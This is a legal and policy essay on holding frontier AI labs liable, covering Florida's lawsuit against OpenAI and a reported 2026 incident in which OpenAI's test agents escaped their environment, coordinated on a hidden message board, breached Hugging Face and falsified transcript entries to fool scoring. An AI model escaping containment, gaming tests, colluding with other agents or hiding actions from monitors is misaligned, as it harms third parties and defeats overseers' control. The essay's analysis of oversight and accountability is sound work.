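Much of the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) is about OpenAI's safety culture. The state makes these allegations, among others:

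- OpenAI moved the launch of its GPT-4o model forward to beat Google by a day, and replaced months of safety testing with one week. Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time.
- In December 2022 Altman told the board that a safety panel had approved features of a coming model. When directors asked for proof, they learned that it had not approved some of them.
- OpenAI promised 20 per cent of its computing power to a team working on the control of future AI, but gave it 1 to 2 per cent and later dissolved it.
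- Tasha McCauley, a former director, testified that there was "a culture of lying" at OpenAI and that other people were copying Altman.

No court has found any of this to be true. Much of it comes from press reports, especially a New Yorker article based on more than 100 interviews, and some from sworn testimony in other cases. Florida does not cite internal records that it obtained itself. Investigators elsewhere may obtain such records. Several states opened a wider inquiry into OpenAI in June 2026, and in August the company received further demands and a subpoena for records.

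The GPT-4o allegation closely resembles the hypothetical Australian lab that cut its tests short and broke only its own promise. Under consumer protection law, such a promise can count as a statement to customers. If a company advertises careful testing and then rushes it, the advertisement may be deceptive even if no law required the tests. Florida has to prove only that OpenAI's claims were likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, not that anyone meant to deceive. To win civil penalties, it must also show that OpenAI knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive.

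Linking the rushed tests to particular harms is harder. The team that Florida says had its work "squeezed" was looking for catastrophic risks, so more time might not have shown how the model would respond to a suicidal teenager. Florida names five people who used GPT-4o with terrible results, but not Ikner, so its best evidence about testing does not clearly connect to the shooting that prosecutors are investigating.

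According to NewsX, OpenAI responded that ChatGPT is a general-purpose tool that hundreds of millions of people use for legitimate purposes, and that it is not responsible for users' crimes.

### Two months in federal court

OpenAI moved Florida's lawsuit to federal court, where it went to Judge Aileen Cannon, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). Florida had sued only under state law, but one count relies on violations of a federal children's privacy law to show that OpenAI acted unfairly. The state called OpenAI's arguments for the move "frivolous" and an attempt to delay, according to Mealey's *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It* (2026).

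The federal court sent the case back to state court in September. Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) reports that the judge found that she lacked jurisdiction and that complete pre-emption did not apply. Complete pre-emption is a rare doctrine under which federal law takes over a subject so fully that a state claim becomes a federal one. The ruling decided only which court would hear the case, so OpenAI can still argue in state court that federal law overrides particular claims.

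### A new crime and a request to stop

On 8 September Uthmeier proposed a law that would make companies criminally liable when their AI products take part in a crime. WUWF's *AG Uthmeier seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026) reports that it would apply to companies with "practical control" over a product's design, training, deployment and safety settings. They could face fines, payments to victims, a court-ordered monitor and a suspension of their business in Florida. Without a special session, legislators cannot consider a bill before March 2027. The law could not apply to the 2025 shooting because the US Constitution bars retroactive criminal laws.

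The most important open question is whether a company could defend itself by proving that it took reasonable precautions, as Britain's failure-to-prevent offences allow. Without such a defence, a careful lab and a reckless one would be equally guilty whenever a user got past their safeguards, and safety culture would affect only the penalty. A monitor would make more sense at the reckless lab, so the law should also specify when judges should appoint one.

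Without waiting for the legislature, Uthmeier asked the state court on 28 September for a temporary injunction, which would apply while the lawsuit continues. Slashdot's *Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development* (2026) quotes the motion's central demand, that OpenAI stop developing its product without "third-party approved safety guardrails". According to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026), the injunction would also require OpenAI to keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT, stop misrepresenting its safety, and stop the chatbot from prolonging conversations to keep users engaged. The motion also targets the chatbot's use of first-person language.

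Florida relies on several incidents involving OpenAI's agents, including the July break-in, and on OpenAI's own calls for regulation. "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast," the state's lawyers wrote. But OpenAI could want rules for every lab and still oppose an order that stops only one.

If the judge agreed, the order would be the closest thing yet to a Millstone-style hold on a frontier lab. It would need to specify who approves the safeguards and by what standard. The order would also go well beyond the original suit, in which Florida asked the court to end harmful practices "in the State of Florida". OpenAI develops its models in California, and a Florida judge may hesitate to stop that work.

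Florida courts normally grant a temporary injunction only if the applicant is likely to win the case and would otherwise suffer irreparable harm. In 2025 Uthmeier failed to get one against Snapchat because a federal judge thought the state law he was enforcing was probably unconstitutional (Bloomberg Government, *Florida Bid to Ban Kids From Snapchat Blocked by Federal Court*, 2025). That ruling does not decide the OpenAI suit, which relies on an older and more general law. The court does not appear to have ruled on the OpenAI motion by early December.

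### Whose intent would make OpenAI an accomplice?

Florida prosecutors normally have to prove that an accomplice consciously intended the crime to happen and did or said something to help. Despite Uthmeier's remark about ChatGPT being a person, it is neither a person nor an employee in law, so a court cannot find it guilty and attribute its guilt to OpenAI, as it could with the supervisor who signed the false valve certificate. Prosecutors therefore have to prove that a human being had the necessary intent.

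They might look for an employee who read Ikner's chats before the shooting. A victim's widow alleges, in a separate lawsuit that Florida cites, that ChatGPT told him when the student union was busy and, minutes before the attack, how his gun worked. An employee who saw those chats and did nothing might have been badly negligent, but is very unlikely to have wanted a murder.

Executives are the other candidates. OpenAI warned in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 that the model might give advice on committing crimes, so its executives knew of the general danger. The US Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a civil case, holding that social media companies had not aided a terrorist attack merely because they knew that terrorists were among their users. Florida's courts need not follow that decision when they apply a state criminal law, but the reasoning fits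 a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. Combining what different employees knew would not help prosecutors much either, because knowing about a danger is not the same as intending to bring it about.

Florida could reply that ChatGPT does more than carry other people's messages, since it writes an answer for each user. Bant's theory that a company intends what its systems reliably do seems to offer Florida little help, because what ChatGPT reliably does is answer questions, and very few of the people who ask about guns are planning a murder.

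A charge of manslaughter by culpable negligence would not require prosecutors to prove intent. They would have to show a reckless disregard for human life, and evidence that OpenAI overruled its safety staff would be directly relevant. However, prosecutors have not announced that theory, and they would still have to prove that OpenAI's conduct caused the deaths.

### Free speech, federal law and causation

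OpenAI has raised a First Amendment defense in the widow's lawsuit. She replied that free speech protections cannot shield the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. In 1997 a federal appeals court let a lawsuit proceed against the publisher of *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers, partly because the publisher had conceded that it intended criminals to use the book. OpenAI has made no such concession, but courts have not settled whether a chatbot's answers count as protected speech. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that they do, at an early stage of a case against another chatbot company, Character.AI.

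The First Amendment does not protect false advertising, so free speech is a weaker defence against the claims about marketing than against Florida's demands about first-person language, which would control how a chatbot words even harmless answers.

OpenAI can also argue that federal law overrides state law. The federal children's privacy law bars states from imposing inconsistent liability, but Florida can reply that it is enforcing the same standard. Section 230 protects online services from many state claims over information that someone else provided. That protection fits a website that hosts users' posts better than a company whose own model wrote the answer, but courts have not settled how it applies to chatbots.

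Causation matters most to the negligence claims and to any manslaughter charge. OpenAI can argue that the gunman chose to kill and could have found the same facts elsewhere. Florida can answer that a foreseeable crime does not break the chain of causation, and that a chatbot that discusses a plan with someone for weeks does more than a search engine. Causation is less of an obstacle for the accomplice theory, because prosecutors do not usually have to prove that the crime would have failed without the accomplice's help.

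The claims about deceptive marketing avoid most of these problems. Florida would have to prove what OpenAI told customers about safety and testing, and that this was misleading, but not that ChatGPT caused a death or that anyone at the company wanted one. If Florida won, the judge could order OpenAI to stop making statements it could not support. The judge might also appoint a monitor, as Cote did at Apple, but with the power to check those statements against the tests.

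## The 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents: what an investigation and a criminal charge could reach

The break-in that Florida cites in its request for an injunction happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The test used AI agents, programs that work through long tasks without step-by-step human direction. To cheat, the agents left their test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they also got into an environment run by a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs, and into an account on a service that OpenAI has not named.

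Nobody told the agents to attack another company, which makes the case awkward for criminal law. But people at OpenAI chose the safeguards, read the alerts and restarted the tests, and a monitor or a court would want to examine those decisions.

### Warnings in May, June and July

OpenAI gave its account on 26 August, in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and a longer technical report. The main events before and after the attack were these:

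| Date | What people at OpenAI saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and some forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July incident did not learn of the board |
| 27 June | Responders traced a security alert to a hacking test whose agents were using the board and moving through the network | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
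| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone or something had taken administrator control of an internal service | They took the service offline and fixed the flaws they had found. Tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | Another alert showed unusual activity | OpenAI stopped the tests, and the next day linked the activity to Hugging Face |

OpenAI believed in early July that it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). The agents compromised Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face cut them off and announced the breach on 16 July, before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. On 20 July it told Hugging Face what it had found, and it told the public a day later.

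OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the July response did not know about the message board, although on-call staff had traced suspicious activity to it eight days before. The case resembles that of the valve maker whose two shifts each assumed the other had run the test, except that nobody at the factory knew about the danger, while at OpenAI some people knew part of it and others approved the restart. If a court were willing to add together what different employees knew, it might find that the company knew its agents were communicating and getting out; otherwise, it might find that nobody knew enough.

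OpenAI ran the tests without the safeguards it gives customers. It had a good reason to leave out the filters that block hacking requests, which would have hidden what the models could do, but that reason did not apply to monitoring. OpenAI already had software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags misconduct, and used it on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these tests. It estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, since OpenAI improved the software after studying the incident.

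The test also gave agents a reason to cheat. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded cheating.

Since then, OpenAI has locked away the research model behind most of the attack and put its largest planned training run of this kind on hold. It now requires monitoring whenever models of this capability use tools in training or tests. Responders are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. OpenAI is also writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. But it already had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, so having a plan is weak evidence of what on-call staff will do during an incident.

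Other labs had this problem too. Slabe (2026) reports in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* that the Hugging Face breach prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. Anthropic found three intrusions it had not noticed, which came from test environments left unsealed because of a misunderstanding. Meta made a similar disclosure in August.

### Six days inside OpenAI

OpenAI let three outsiders investigate the agents' behavior. Two came from METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI under control. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is the closest thing yet to a monitor's report on a frontier lab.

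The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke in some depth with nine researchers. OpenAI gave them 1.2 million message-board entries and about 1,300 transcripts, which record what each agent did and the reasoning it wrote down. The investigators took no fee, but they used about $400,000 of free computing from OpenAI to analyse the material. That is about $67,000 per day on site, excluding salaries. Gallo and colleagues' estimate for an average monitorship works out at $32,000 to $53,000 per calendar day, including the monitor's team. An order appointing a monitor at a lab would therefore need to specify who pays for computing.

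Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. Agents often wrote that their actions were outside their task, and one reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of the transcripts found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which one did. At least 96 transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified while looking for ways to fool the test's scoring system.

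The investigators found the falsified entries only on their third visit. The original plan was a single two-day visit, and OpenAI selected the first 285 or so transcripts. OpenAI later calculated that these covered roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity. After the investigators warned in their drafts that they might be missing important events, OpenAI invited them back and supplied a nearly complete set. OpenAI deserves credit for that, but it could have refused. At Millstone, Little Harbor chose which workers to interview, and a lab's monitor would need a similar right to choose which transcripts to read.

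The transcripts often ran to millions of words, too much for three people to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also powered about 5 per cent of the attacking agents. The model made mistakes that took them some time to catch, and they could not rule out that it had misled them deliberately. A monitor could reduce that risk by repeating important parts of the analysis with another company's model, if the lab's security rules allowed it.

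OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning to thirty. In return, the investigators could describe the terms they worked under and say whether OpenAI had cut anything important. They wrote that it had cut nothing important except where the report noted it. The public received no such assurance about the monitor's report on HSBC.

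METR also admitted to a conflict of interest that most monitors would recognise. It depends on good relations with AI companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future. It says these concerns affected judgement calls in drafting and editing, although it stands by its conclusions. Bromwich could risk annoying Apple because a judge had appointed him and kept him in place.

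The narrow scope was a bigger limitation than the editing. The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, all about the models and the test:

- which models took part
- what instructions they had
- what they did
- how they reasoned
- whether they hid their actions
- whether they worked together
- whether the test itself contributed, a question that OpenAI asked them to add

Under the agreement, the report did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how the behaviour arose in training, or how good OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were. Readers therefore cannot learn from it why on-call staff let the June test continue, what the person who approved the July restart had been told, or whether anyone was under pressure to finish. Those answers would reveal far more about OpenAI's safety culture than the number of messages the agents sent.

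METR has called for deeper investigations of such incidents. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to search training data for similar behaviour and, ideally, to retrain models with parts of the data removed. That would help explain the agents' behaviour, but not the managers' decisions. A monitor with powers like those of TD Bank's monitor could also demand the on-call log for 27 June, the approval for the restart and the May team's messages to its managers. It could then ask whether anyone had objected, and what happened to them.

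### A crime with nobody to charge

Slabe points out that a person who did what the agents did would have committed several crimes. But prosecutors cannot charge an AI agent, because it is not a legal person and, as Mukherjee and Chang (2026) explain in *Operational Agency*, cannot have a guilty mind.

As in Florida's investigation, prosecutors would need a guilty person. US hacking law generally punishes people who knowingly or intentionally enter a computer without permission. Nothing OpenAI or the investigators have published suggests that anyone at the company wanted the agents to break into Hugging Face, or knew about the break-in until a week after the attack ended. The on-call staff who let the June test continue may have been careless, but carelessness is not enough for that crime.

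A similar problem arose in 2018, when one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian. Mukherjee and Chang note that prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. Other prosecutors later charged the safety driver, who was the easiest person to blame but had not designed the system.

*AI Accountability from the Outside In* (Petrin, 2026) argues that gaps like this, where no person or company can be held responsible for a harm, are "possible but likely rare", because most harm can be traced to a company's failures in design, testing or supervision. Petrin allows for exceptions, including offences that require an intent or knowledge that nobody behind the AI had. The break-in seems to fit that exception in criminal law. Hugging Face could probably still have sued OpenAI for negligence, a civil claim that does not require intent. It worked with OpenAI on repairs instead, which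 Slabe considers a rational choice for a smaller company that depends on the rest of the industry. As a result, no court has examined OpenAI's precautions.

### Treating the software as an employee

Mihailis Diamantis, an American law professor, predicted this problem in Oxford Law Blogs (2019). He wrote that the law identifies corporate misconduct with employee misconduct, so companies will become harder to hold liable as software replaces employees. In *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020), he proposed treating the algorithms a company relies on as part of the company's mind. He later developed a labour model, which the NYU Journal of Law & Business describes as treating AI as an employee if the company has substantial control over it and benefits substantially from it. The ordinary American rule would then apply, and the company would be liable for the software much as it is for the supervisor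 who signs a false valve certificate.

OpenAI's case would test both conditions. The company set the agents' tasks, supplied their computing power and could shut them down, but the agents got around its controls. OpenAI wanted the results of the test, but results obtained by cheating are useless to it. Prosecutors could reply that US courts have convicted companies even when the employees who committed the crime were disobeying instructions.

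Proving a guilty mind would be harder. According to Slabe, Diamantis would let courts infer one from patterns of harmful conduct. The transcripts contain plenty of evidence of a pattern, including agents' statements that the attack was out of scope. But finding that evidence took $400,000 of computing and OpenAI's cooperation, and a model's written reasoning may not reliably show why it acted.

Slabe mainly objects that, under this approach, a company's precautions don't affect whether it is guilty. That is already true when a human employee commits the crime, but it means that convictions would not reliably show which labs have a bad safety culture.

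### An offence of failing to prevent harm

Slabe proposes a new offence instead, modelled on Britain's section 199. Prosecutors would have to prove two things:

- An AI system's conduct caused harm above a threshold set in the statute. They would not have to prove that the system knew or intended anything.
- The company developed and deployed the system. Deployment would include using it internally.

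The company could then avoid conviction by proving that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent such harm. Unlike section 199, the offence would not require an underlying crime. Slabe calls it, in substance, a negligence offence with the burden of proof reversed.

The second element looks easy to prove against OpenAI, which built the models and ran them itself. Causation is also simpler than in Florida's case over the university shooting, because OpenAI has no criminal customer to blame.

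Whether the harm was serious enough would depend on the law's threshold. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained some internal data. Hugging Face also had to investigate and repair its systems. But there are no reports of injuries, and a law aimed at catastrophes might require much greater harm.

If the harm did count, the trial would turn on OpenAI's precautions:

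| Issue | Evidence for OpenAI | Evidence for prosecutors |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | It had tested the isolated environment, and the agents escaped through flaws that nobody had known about | The environment relied on a shared service, and OpenAI had removed other safeguards from models it was testing for hacking ability |
| Monitoring | Security tools raised alerts in June and July | Its software for monitoring reasoning was not running on these tests |
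| Response to warnings | In July it took the affected service offline, fixed the known flaws and told the service's developer | Staff had seen signs of trouble in May and June, and tests resumed two days after responders found the July compromise |
| Foreseeability | It calls this the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation | Its agents had already taken control of one of its own internal services |

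OpenAI has said that, with hindsight, some early signals should have led to an earlier response. Prosecutors would quote that statement, but a court would have to judge what was reasonable in early July, before anyone knew the outcome. The disclosures by Anthropic and Meta could help OpenAI show that its precautions were normal for the industry, but a court could still find that the whole industry had been careless.

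The defence concerns what OpenAI did before the attack, so the company's openness afterwards would not establish it. Prosecutors could still consider that openness when deciding whether to charge the company.

### Should a careful lab have a defence?

Slabe cites Gabriel Weil, who would make AI developers pay for the damage their systems cause however careful they had been, as keepers of wild animals do. Slabe is sympathetic to that rule in civil law, which mainly aims to compensate victims. He rejects it for a serious crime because a conviction is supposed to condemn, and condemning a company that can prove it did everything right would make convictions mean less. He adds that US courts mostly confine criminal liability without fault to regulatory offences with modest penalties.

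His argument about condemnation is persuasive. His argument that liability without fault would deter useful work on AI is weaker, because the civil rule he is willing to consider could also deter it. Under that rule, though, a lab must pay for any damage, so it has a reason to look for precautions that no court would have thought to require. If the lab had a defence, it could stop once its precautions looked reasonable.

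Petrin doubts that a general rule of liability without fault suits AI, since the risks vary widely between uses, but he accepts that narrower rules may be appropriate. Testing a model's hacking ability with its safeguards off could be a good candidate for such a rule. Few labs do it, the danger is obvious, and the lab has far more control over the test than any potential victim. Labs would then pay for any damage these tests caused outside the lab, and criminal courts would deal only with labs that had been careless.

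### Vague standards, silence and near misses

One objection to Slabe's offence is that nobody can yet say what counts as reasonable precautions for a test like this, so a lab might not find out until a jury decided. Britain dealt with the same problem by publishing guidance on fraud prevention before section 199 took effect, and a government could do the same for AI tests. But guidance tends to become a checklist, and OpenAI could have met a requirement for an incident response plan before July. A court would also have to examine who received each alert, whether they had the authority to stop the test, and whether they believed they would get into trouble for stopping it.

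The threat of prosecution might also make labs disclose less. OpenAI disclosed that one of its teams had seen warning signs in May, and it gave outsiders more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. If these disclosures could have helped convict the company, its lawyers might have advised against them. Anthropic found its three intrusions because it went looking for them, and a lab that feared prosecution might decide not to look. Putting the burden of proof on the company helps only a little, because a lab could keep excellent records of its precautions and still avoid investigating whether they had failed. Legislators could offer leniency to labs that report incidents promptly and impose separate penalties on those that hide them.

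Slabe hopes a prosecution would become a public trial of a lab's safeguards. British experience suggests such trials would be rare, since most large bribery cases under a similar offence ended in settlements or guilty pleas. A settlement could still be useful if it put a monitor in the lab with access to the records that OpenAI's outside investigators did not cover.

The hardest problem to fix is the harm threshold. Slabe asks how many near misses society will tolerate, but the offence he proposes would not apply to a near miss. In May, OpenAI's agents reached the internet without permission, and in June they took over an internal service. Those were the best times to intervene, but neither incident appears to have seriously harmed anyone outside the company, so prosecutors would have had no case. Lowering the threshold would cover more near misses, but also many trivial faults.

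A duty modelled on workplace safety law would avoid this problem. If it covered how frontier labs contain and monitor dangerous tests, prosecutors could bring a case over the way a lab handled an alert like the one on 27 June, even if its agents never reached another company.

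## European and US duties on frontier labs' risk culture and conduct

Frontier labs already have some duties that apply before anyone is hurt. In Europe's code of practice, labs promise to look after their own risk culture. California requires them to follow the safety frameworks they write, and New York will do the same from January 2027. A draft bill in Congress would put government evaluators inside the companies.

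### Europe's "healthy risk culture"

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to test them, reduce their "systemic" (very large-scale) risks, secure them and report serious incidents. The Act does not list culture among these duties, but the code of practice that the European Commission (2025) published to help companies comply covers it. Signatories promise in Measure 8.3 of the code's Safety and Security chapter to promote a healthy risk culture and ensure that the people responsible for systemic risks take a reasoned and balanced approach to them.

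The measure gives seven examples of what would indicate such a culture:

- Leaders set the tone, for instance by clearly explaining the company's safety framework to staff.
- Staff can discuss decisions about systemic risk openly and challenge them.
- The people who assess and reduce risks have enough independence, and their incentives discourage excessive risk-taking and biased assessments.
- Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know where to raise them and understand the framework.
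- Staff actually use the internal reporting channels, and the company acts on what they report.
- The company reminds staff of its whistleblower protection policy every year and makes the policy easy to find.
- The company does not retaliate against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks that they reasonably believe to be true. Retaliation includes bad evaluations and a hostile workplace as well as dismissal.

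Several of the organisations in the older cases would have failed on these points. Wells Fargo's sales targets rewarded the wrong behaviour, Boeing's staff doubted that its reporting programme was anonymous, and Millstone's managers punished people who raised concerns. The measure also applies earlier than Australia's culture provisions, which matter only once a prosecutor has an offence to charge.

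It is much vaguer than the test at Millstone. The seven indicators are only examples, and a signatory can promote a healthy culture in other ways. No survey result counts as a pass, whereas Little Harbor had a published pass mark for each of its criteria. METR's (2025) template for labs' safety frameworks includes a heading for risk culture, but a lab could put just a few reassuring sentences under it. Signatories must give the full framework to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, but they need only publish a summary, and only where that helps to assess or reduce systemic risk.

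### What the AI Office can do

Signing the code is optional. Companies can show in other ways that they comply with the Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign, so it never made the code's promise about culture.

A signatory with a terrible culture has not necessarily broken the law. The AI Office would have to show that the company failed in a duty under the Act, such as the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks. Evidence that managers ignored their testers could help prove that, much as a jury in a British corporate manslaughter trial can consider a company's "accepted practices" when deciding how bad a breach was.

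The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through outside experts, and order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a lab with $20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be $600 million. The Commission must take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine, which gives labs one reason to sign it.

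As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have fined a lab under these rules, but it has had the power for only four months. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A bigger gap is that the powers cover documents and models, and do not obviously let the AI Office interview testers it picks at random, which was how Little Harbor learned most of what it knew about Millstone.

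### Following a framework the lab wrote

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act follows much the same model. The main duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A lab that built equally capable models with fewer operations could therefore fall outside the law.

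| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Safety framework | The lab must publish one and follow it | The same |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours |
| Whistleblowers | Protects staff who work on serious risks, and requires an anonymous reporting channel | No special protections beyond the state's general employment law |
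| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

California's *SB 53* carries a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state attorney general can seek. That is small for a company with revenue in the billions, although a court could find several violations in one episode.

SB 53's whistleblower provisions come closest to regulating culture. Each month, a large lab must update anyone who has used its anonymous channel on its response, and each quarter it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors. The quarterly rule might also help shareholders, who in Delaware now depend largely on formal records such as board papers to start a lawsuit. Directors will find it harder to deny knowing about a tester's warning if it has to reach them in writing.

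*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the reasoning behind SB 53. Legislators risk locking in bad rules if they act too early and leaving people exposed if they wait. SB 53 therefore lets labs choose their own precautions, but requires them to disclose the evidence and gives public bodies some power to check it. This is a reasonable start when nobody knows which precautions work best, but it depends on the checking. Singer and colleagues say California still needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and to make sure it hears about serious incidents.

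### The first complaint

An early complaint under SB 53 came in February 2026, five weeks after the law took effect. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had broken its own framework by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

OpenAI had rated the model "high" for cybersecurity risk, its first model to reach that level. The company's framework called for safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the launch.

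OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It admitted that the wording was ambiguous, but said it had clarified this in the safety report released with the model. OpenAI interprets the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only if a model combines high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy, but also that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on proxy tests. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, weaker model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

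The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating, and it does not appear to have brought a case over the release. OpenAI may have been right about what the rule was intended to mean. But a lab should not be able to decide what a legally binding rule means in a report published the same day it relies on that interpretation. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, and they could treat safety frameworks the same way. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, found the alleged breach especially embarrassing because the law requires so little. He said a lab must "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", communicate honestly about it and not violate it.

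### Did OpenAI have to report the break-in?

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 tested the other main duty, incident reporting. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) concludes that OpenAI arguably did not have to report the break-in under SB 53, the RAISE Act or a similar Illinois law, SB 315. All three laws define a "critical safety incident" identically.

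The definition has four categories. Three of them require actual harm, from bodily injury up to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. That leaves a fourth category, for a model that deceives its developer. Arnold and Llerena divided it into three elements, all of which must be present:

- The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The agents did bypass restrictions, but it was not clear in July whether they had tried to hide this or had simply used every available way to solve the task.
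- This happened outside a test designed to produce the behaviour. The condition was arguably met, because OpenAI was testing hacking skills in a closed environment and had not planned an attack on a real company.
- The incident showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena thought this the hardest element to satisfy, because the break-in injured nobody, did limited financial damage and was a long way from mass casualties.

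California reached the same conclusion. Mission Local reported that an official from the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". But he spoke before Wijk and colleagues published their finding that agents had falsified entries in their own transcripts. That finding strengthens the case that deception occurred, but not necessarily that the risk of catastrophe was higher.

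Arnold and Llerena's best objection is that it makes little sense to require proof of deception before a lab has to report. A reporting law is supposed to get officials the details, and without them officials often cannot tell whether a model deceived anyone or whether the public is in more danger. When a report is due, it need contain little more than the date and a short summary. Arnold and Llerena would have labs report surprising behaviour, signs of advanced ability in fields such as biology and hacking, and security failures, even if nobody was harmed. They would also let regulators adjust the list and investigate.

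They acknowledge that wider reporting can backfire. If a lab has to report only when it carries out a risk assessment, it has a reason to skip the assessment or do it badly. They propose setting minimum requirements for assessments and letting labs combine and anonymise some reports. This would also help address the concern that labs stop looking for problems when they fear prosecution.

Europe's code is broader on this point. Signatories must normally send the AI Office an initial report within five days of learning that one of their models was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack. One difficulty in applying this to the July attack is that the research model behind most of it was not on the market, although GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part, was on the market.

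In August, OpenAI asked California to toughen SB 53 by requiring monitoring of new models during training and evaluation and stronger cybersecurity throughout development (Fortune, 2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* notes that OpenAI itself had disclosed the break-in. Without that disclosure, the state might have learned much less. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53 at all.

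### California sues anyway

The reporting threshold did not stop Attorney General Rob Bonta from acting. He opened an investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued on 15 November (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

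The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is the closest any US state has come to suing a lab over its culture. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and a predictable result of OpenAI's internal culture. The state alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that such tests were strictly controlled and constantly overseen. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

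California is suing OpenAI under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws. Unfair competition law lets the state sue over misleading statements to the public and over business practices that break another law, so California can pursue OpenAI without first proving that the break-in was a reportable incident. This resembles Florida's use of consumer protection law, but California's allegations are much closer to the conduct that caused the harm.

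SB 53's duty to follow a framework might also matter, because it has no threshold of deaths or damage. A large lab's framework must explain how it manages catastrophic risks from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. If OpenAI promised such a precaution and left it out of the July tests, it could have broken that promise even though it had nothing to report.

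### When the lab rewrites the promise

A lab can also change its own rules if it finds them inconvenient. In its first safety framework, the 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. A new version in February 2026 dropped the unilateral commitment to pause.

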